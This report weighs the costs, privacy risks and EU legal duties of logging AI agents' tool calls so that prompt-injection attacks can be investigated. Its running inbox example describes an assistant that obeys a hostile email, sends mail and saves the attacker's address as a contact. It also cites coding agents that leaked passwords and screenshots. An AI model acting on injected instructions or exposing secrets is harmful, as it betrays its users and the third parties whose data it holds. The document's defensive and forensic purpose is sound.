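Companies can reduce the cost of review by having ordinary software choose what the model reads. If the software selects 2% of the log, as in Anthropic's search of its transcripts, the example company will pay $50 a day. Human review costs more. If the software flags one call in a thousand for a person to check, and each check takes a minute, the 500 daily alerts will take just over eight hours.

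### Delay and engineering

In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, logging an action added a median of 22 microseconds, or about 11 milliseconds a day for an agent making 500 calls. The slowest kind of record, which compares the agent's history before and after the harness shortens it, added 82 microseconds. These times come from one test program, and a harness that waits for a remote server to confirm each entry would also add network delay.

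Checking a tool call before it runs delays the call. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system whose scan added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, or about four seconds over 500 calls. A check that needs a language model adds the time of a model call. Filtering causes these delays more than logging does, so a company that wants only a record can avoid them.

The engineering time is harder to estimate. Shah and Kathrotia say their design requires no changes to the model, because developers add a wrapper to the harness around each transfer of information. They suggest starting with tool calls and approvals, then adding source labels, records of rewritten text and finally records of undone work. They don't report how many hours any of this took. Developers also have to check the records whenever they add a tool or change the harness.

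### Private data in the log

A log of tool results collects whatever the agent reads. When the assistant in the inbox example fetches ten emails, all ten go into the log, although only one is hostile. The senders may have written about an illness, a dispute at work or an unannounced product. They didn't choose to use the assistant and probably don't know that the log has a copy of their message. If the user deletes an email, the copy in the log remains.

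Agents also read passwords. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and leaked live passwords. A log of full tool results would have stored another copy of the passwords each time, so the log meant to help investigators would also have exposed them to theft.

A log of employees' agents can also be used to monitor the employees. It records what each person asked for, when they were working and which requests the harness refused. A manager could use it to compare staff even if the company set it up to catch attackers. Employees who expect this may switch to an assistant that the company doesn't log, and the security team would then have no record of what that assistant does.

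A central log is also an attractive target for intruders because it collects pieces of emails, customer records and source code, which are normally kept in separate systems with separate access rules. An intruder who steals the example company's log gets the results of 90 million tool calls without hijacking any agents.

The news site Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in an exposed storage area, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats*, 2026). The files also included business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed that anyone took the data for malicious use. Chat logs contain what people chose to type, but a log of tool results would also contain what the agent fetched.

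Other records of agents' work have also become public. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. Both cases show that such data can leak, but not how often it does.

### Hashing and redaction

To protect sensitive values, the log can store a hash of each one instead of the value itself, and an investigator can still look for exact matches. To find the stranger in the inbox example, software could hash every address in the user's contacts and list the send calls whose recipient matches none of them. This would find the right entries without showing anyone's address, and the investigator could then get the stranger's address from the mail server's records.

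Plain hashes give little protection to values that are easy to guess, because anyone who steals the log can hash a list of candidates and look for matches. A company's staff directory might contain only a few thousand email addresses. Even a billion possible phone numbers would take 100 seconds to hash at ten million hashes a second.

A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the thief doesn't also have the key, so the key has to be kept away from the log. Shah and Kathrotia propose keyed hashes for identifiers, such as those of text segments and rules. But they would keep tool arguments and transcripts in full, in an encrypted or access-controlled store, because reviewers may need to read them.

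Hashing a whole email would hinder an investigation much more than hashing an address. The hash can confirm that an email still in the mailbox is the one the agent read. But if somebody has deleted the email, the investigator can't recover the injected instruction, rerun the agent on it or use it to train a filter. A search by hash would also miss a slightly reworded copy of the email.

Redaction removes the sensitive parts of a log entry and keeps the rest. Software can replace each password or card number with a label before the entry reaches the log. It works best on values with a fixed format, and less well on a sentence about someone's health. Like a filter, it can remove too little or too much. If 1% of the example company's 500,000 daily results contain a secret, and the software removes 99% of these secrets, 50 a day will still get into the log, or 9,000 in 180 days. The software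 might also delete the stranger's address or the injected instruction.

Redaction can also hide which passwords an attacker obtained. If each password were replaced with a numbered label, such as "mail password 3", the investigator would know which one to change without seeing it. Screenshots need different treatment because a keyed hash can't replace an image. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant part of the screen or only what changed between screenshots, or blacking out personal data.

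### Deleting content early

Deleting logs sooner limits the damage from a leak. If the example company keeps its log for 30 days instead of 180, an intruder can take the results of 15 million calls instead of 90 million.

The risk is that the evidence will be gone when somebody discovers the attack. Suppose the time from attack to discovery averages *m* days and follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are more common than long ones. If the company keeps entries for *T* days, the share of attacks it discovers while the evidence still exists is

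1 − e^(−T/m)

If incidents are discovered after an average of 60 days, a 30-day log would still hold the evidence in 39% of cases and a 180-day log in 95%. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff found a fourth security incident that dated from January, so a 180-day limit would probably have deleted the transcript before they found it.

Long-term memory makes early deletion harder still. Shah and Kathrotia say that if text from a session ends up in an agent's memory, the harness must keep that part of the session for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise nobody can trace the memory back to its source. In the inbox example, the assistant saved the stranger's address as a contact for invoices. If the company deletes that session's log after 30 days but keeps the saved address, it will look like any other contact. The company could avoid this by deleting memories along with their source logs, but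 it would lose useful memories too.

Deletion can also conflict with a hash chain, since nobody can recalculate an entry's hash once part of the entry is gone. In Shah and Kathrotia's records, the chain contains only a hash of the content, which is stored elsewhere, so the company can delete an old email and still check the order and integrity of the remaining records. The content's hash should be keyed too, or a thief could use it to test guesses about the deleted text.

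### Encryption and selective recording

Encryption with controlled access hinders an investigation the least, because it keeps the full content. An intruder who copies the files can't read them without the key. A company might let its security staff see times and tool names but require a second person's approval to open any content. Shah and Kathrotia describe a stricter version in a national system that identifies the owners of agents. Two public agencies hold separate parts of the record, and identifying an owner requires a separate legal order to each agency.

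Encryption doesn't protect against misuse by people who hold the key, and if the company loses the key, it can no longer read the log. Encryption also complicates automatic monitoring, because software that looks for failed attacks has to read the content as it arrives. The company must either let that software decrypt the content or limit it to the unencrypted fields.

Another approach is to record the tool, time and outcome of every call, but the content only when a call looks risky. In the inbox example, the company would keep the recipient and text of the email that the assistant sent. But reading unread mail doesn't look risky, so the log would leave out the stranger's email, and an investigator couldn't tell from the log why the assistant sent its own.

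Keeping all content for a short time would help with this. Suppose the example company stores full content for seven days, then keeps it only for sessions that included a risky call. If those sessions account for 5% of the data, the company holds about 70 gigabytes from the latest week, 87 gigabytes of older content and 64 gigabytes of short records. The total is about 220 gigabytes, an eighth of the full log. It includes the stranger's email because the same session included a risky call.

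This still depends on recognising risky calls within a week. A simple rule might miss refunds for the wrong amount, like those in Zhang and colleagues' cases, and discard the evidence. The short records also carry a privacy risk, because times, tools and recipients are enough to show when an employee works and whom they write to.

### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to logs that contain personal data. Article 5 sets several principles that bear on them:

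- Purpose limitation: an organisation must collect the data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation: the data must be limited to what those purposes require.
- Storage limitation: the organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.
- Security: the organisation must protect the data against unauthorised use and accidental loss.
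- Accountability: the organisation must be able to show that it complies.

Article 5 of the GDPR sets no maximum retention period, and *How long should personal data be held*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, confirms that the regulation sets no specific periods for different types of data. An organisation must delete data once it no longer needs it for the original purpose. The chance that emails might be useful one day is therefore a weak reason to keep every one an agent has read, and a record of how long past attacks took to discover would be a better reason.

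Purpose limitation also restricts other uses of the log. A company that collects tool calls to investigate attacks can't assume it may use them to rate employees. Training a filter on users' mail is closer to the security purpose, but the company should still state this use before collecting the data.

The GDPR can also be a reason to keep a larger log. Its security principle requires companies to protect personal data against unauthorised access, and a record of what agents did can help a company detect such access or find out whose data an attacker took.

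### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and some AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that summarises mail probably isn't high-risk, while an agent that screens job applications may be.

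| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, which develop a system or put it on the market | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

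According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the records are for identifying risks and major changes to the system, and for monitoring the system in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether a log must contain full tool results. Under the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, authorities can ask a provider for access to its logs if they give reasons.

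Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so the 180-day limit in the storage example would fall slightly short. Both retention duties apply unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, sets a different rule. The AI Act therefore doesn't let companies keep personal data for six months regardless of the GDPR.

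According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This requirement doesn't itself limit what managers may do with the logs.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the duties for high-risk uses such as employment and credit were originally set to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The amendments left the wording of the three articles unchanged.

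Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore use an older high-risk agent for years without these logging duties, although the GDPR would still apply to any personal data in its logs.

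Some researchers want fuller logs than companies usually keep. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many failures to confusion over who is responsible for what or to poor human oversight. Recording how people and AI interact could show whether a supervisor really checked a decision. But it would also log more of the supervisor's behaviour, which is what critics of workplace monitoring worry about.

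### Where the disagreement remains

Critics and defenders of logging agree that investigating an attack doesn't require a readable copy of every password. Both can accept a short record of every call, with restricted access to any content the company keeps. OpenTelemetry's option of storing content separately would allow this.

The main disagreement is over how much content to keep and for how long. Wang, Sun and colleagues found in their survey that detailed logs don't necessarily give investigators enough evidence. The links between pieces of text that mattered so much in Shah and Kathrotia's tests can be stored as keyed hashes. This suggests that a log with little readable content could still be useful, although an investigator may need to read the email that misled the agent.

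Companies could settle much of this if they knew how long attacks go unnoticed, how often agent logs leak, how many secrets redaction misses in real tool results, and how often an investigation fails because the content is missing. Research has concentrated on other questions. Of the 50 papers Chen and colleagues reviewed, 33 presented attacks, defences or benchmarks, while three were audits and two dealt with operations.

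The last of these questions would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take incidents with complete logs, give one group of investigators the full logs and another only the short records, and compare how many causes each group finds. If the second group found nearly as many, companies would have little reason to keep months of other people's email.
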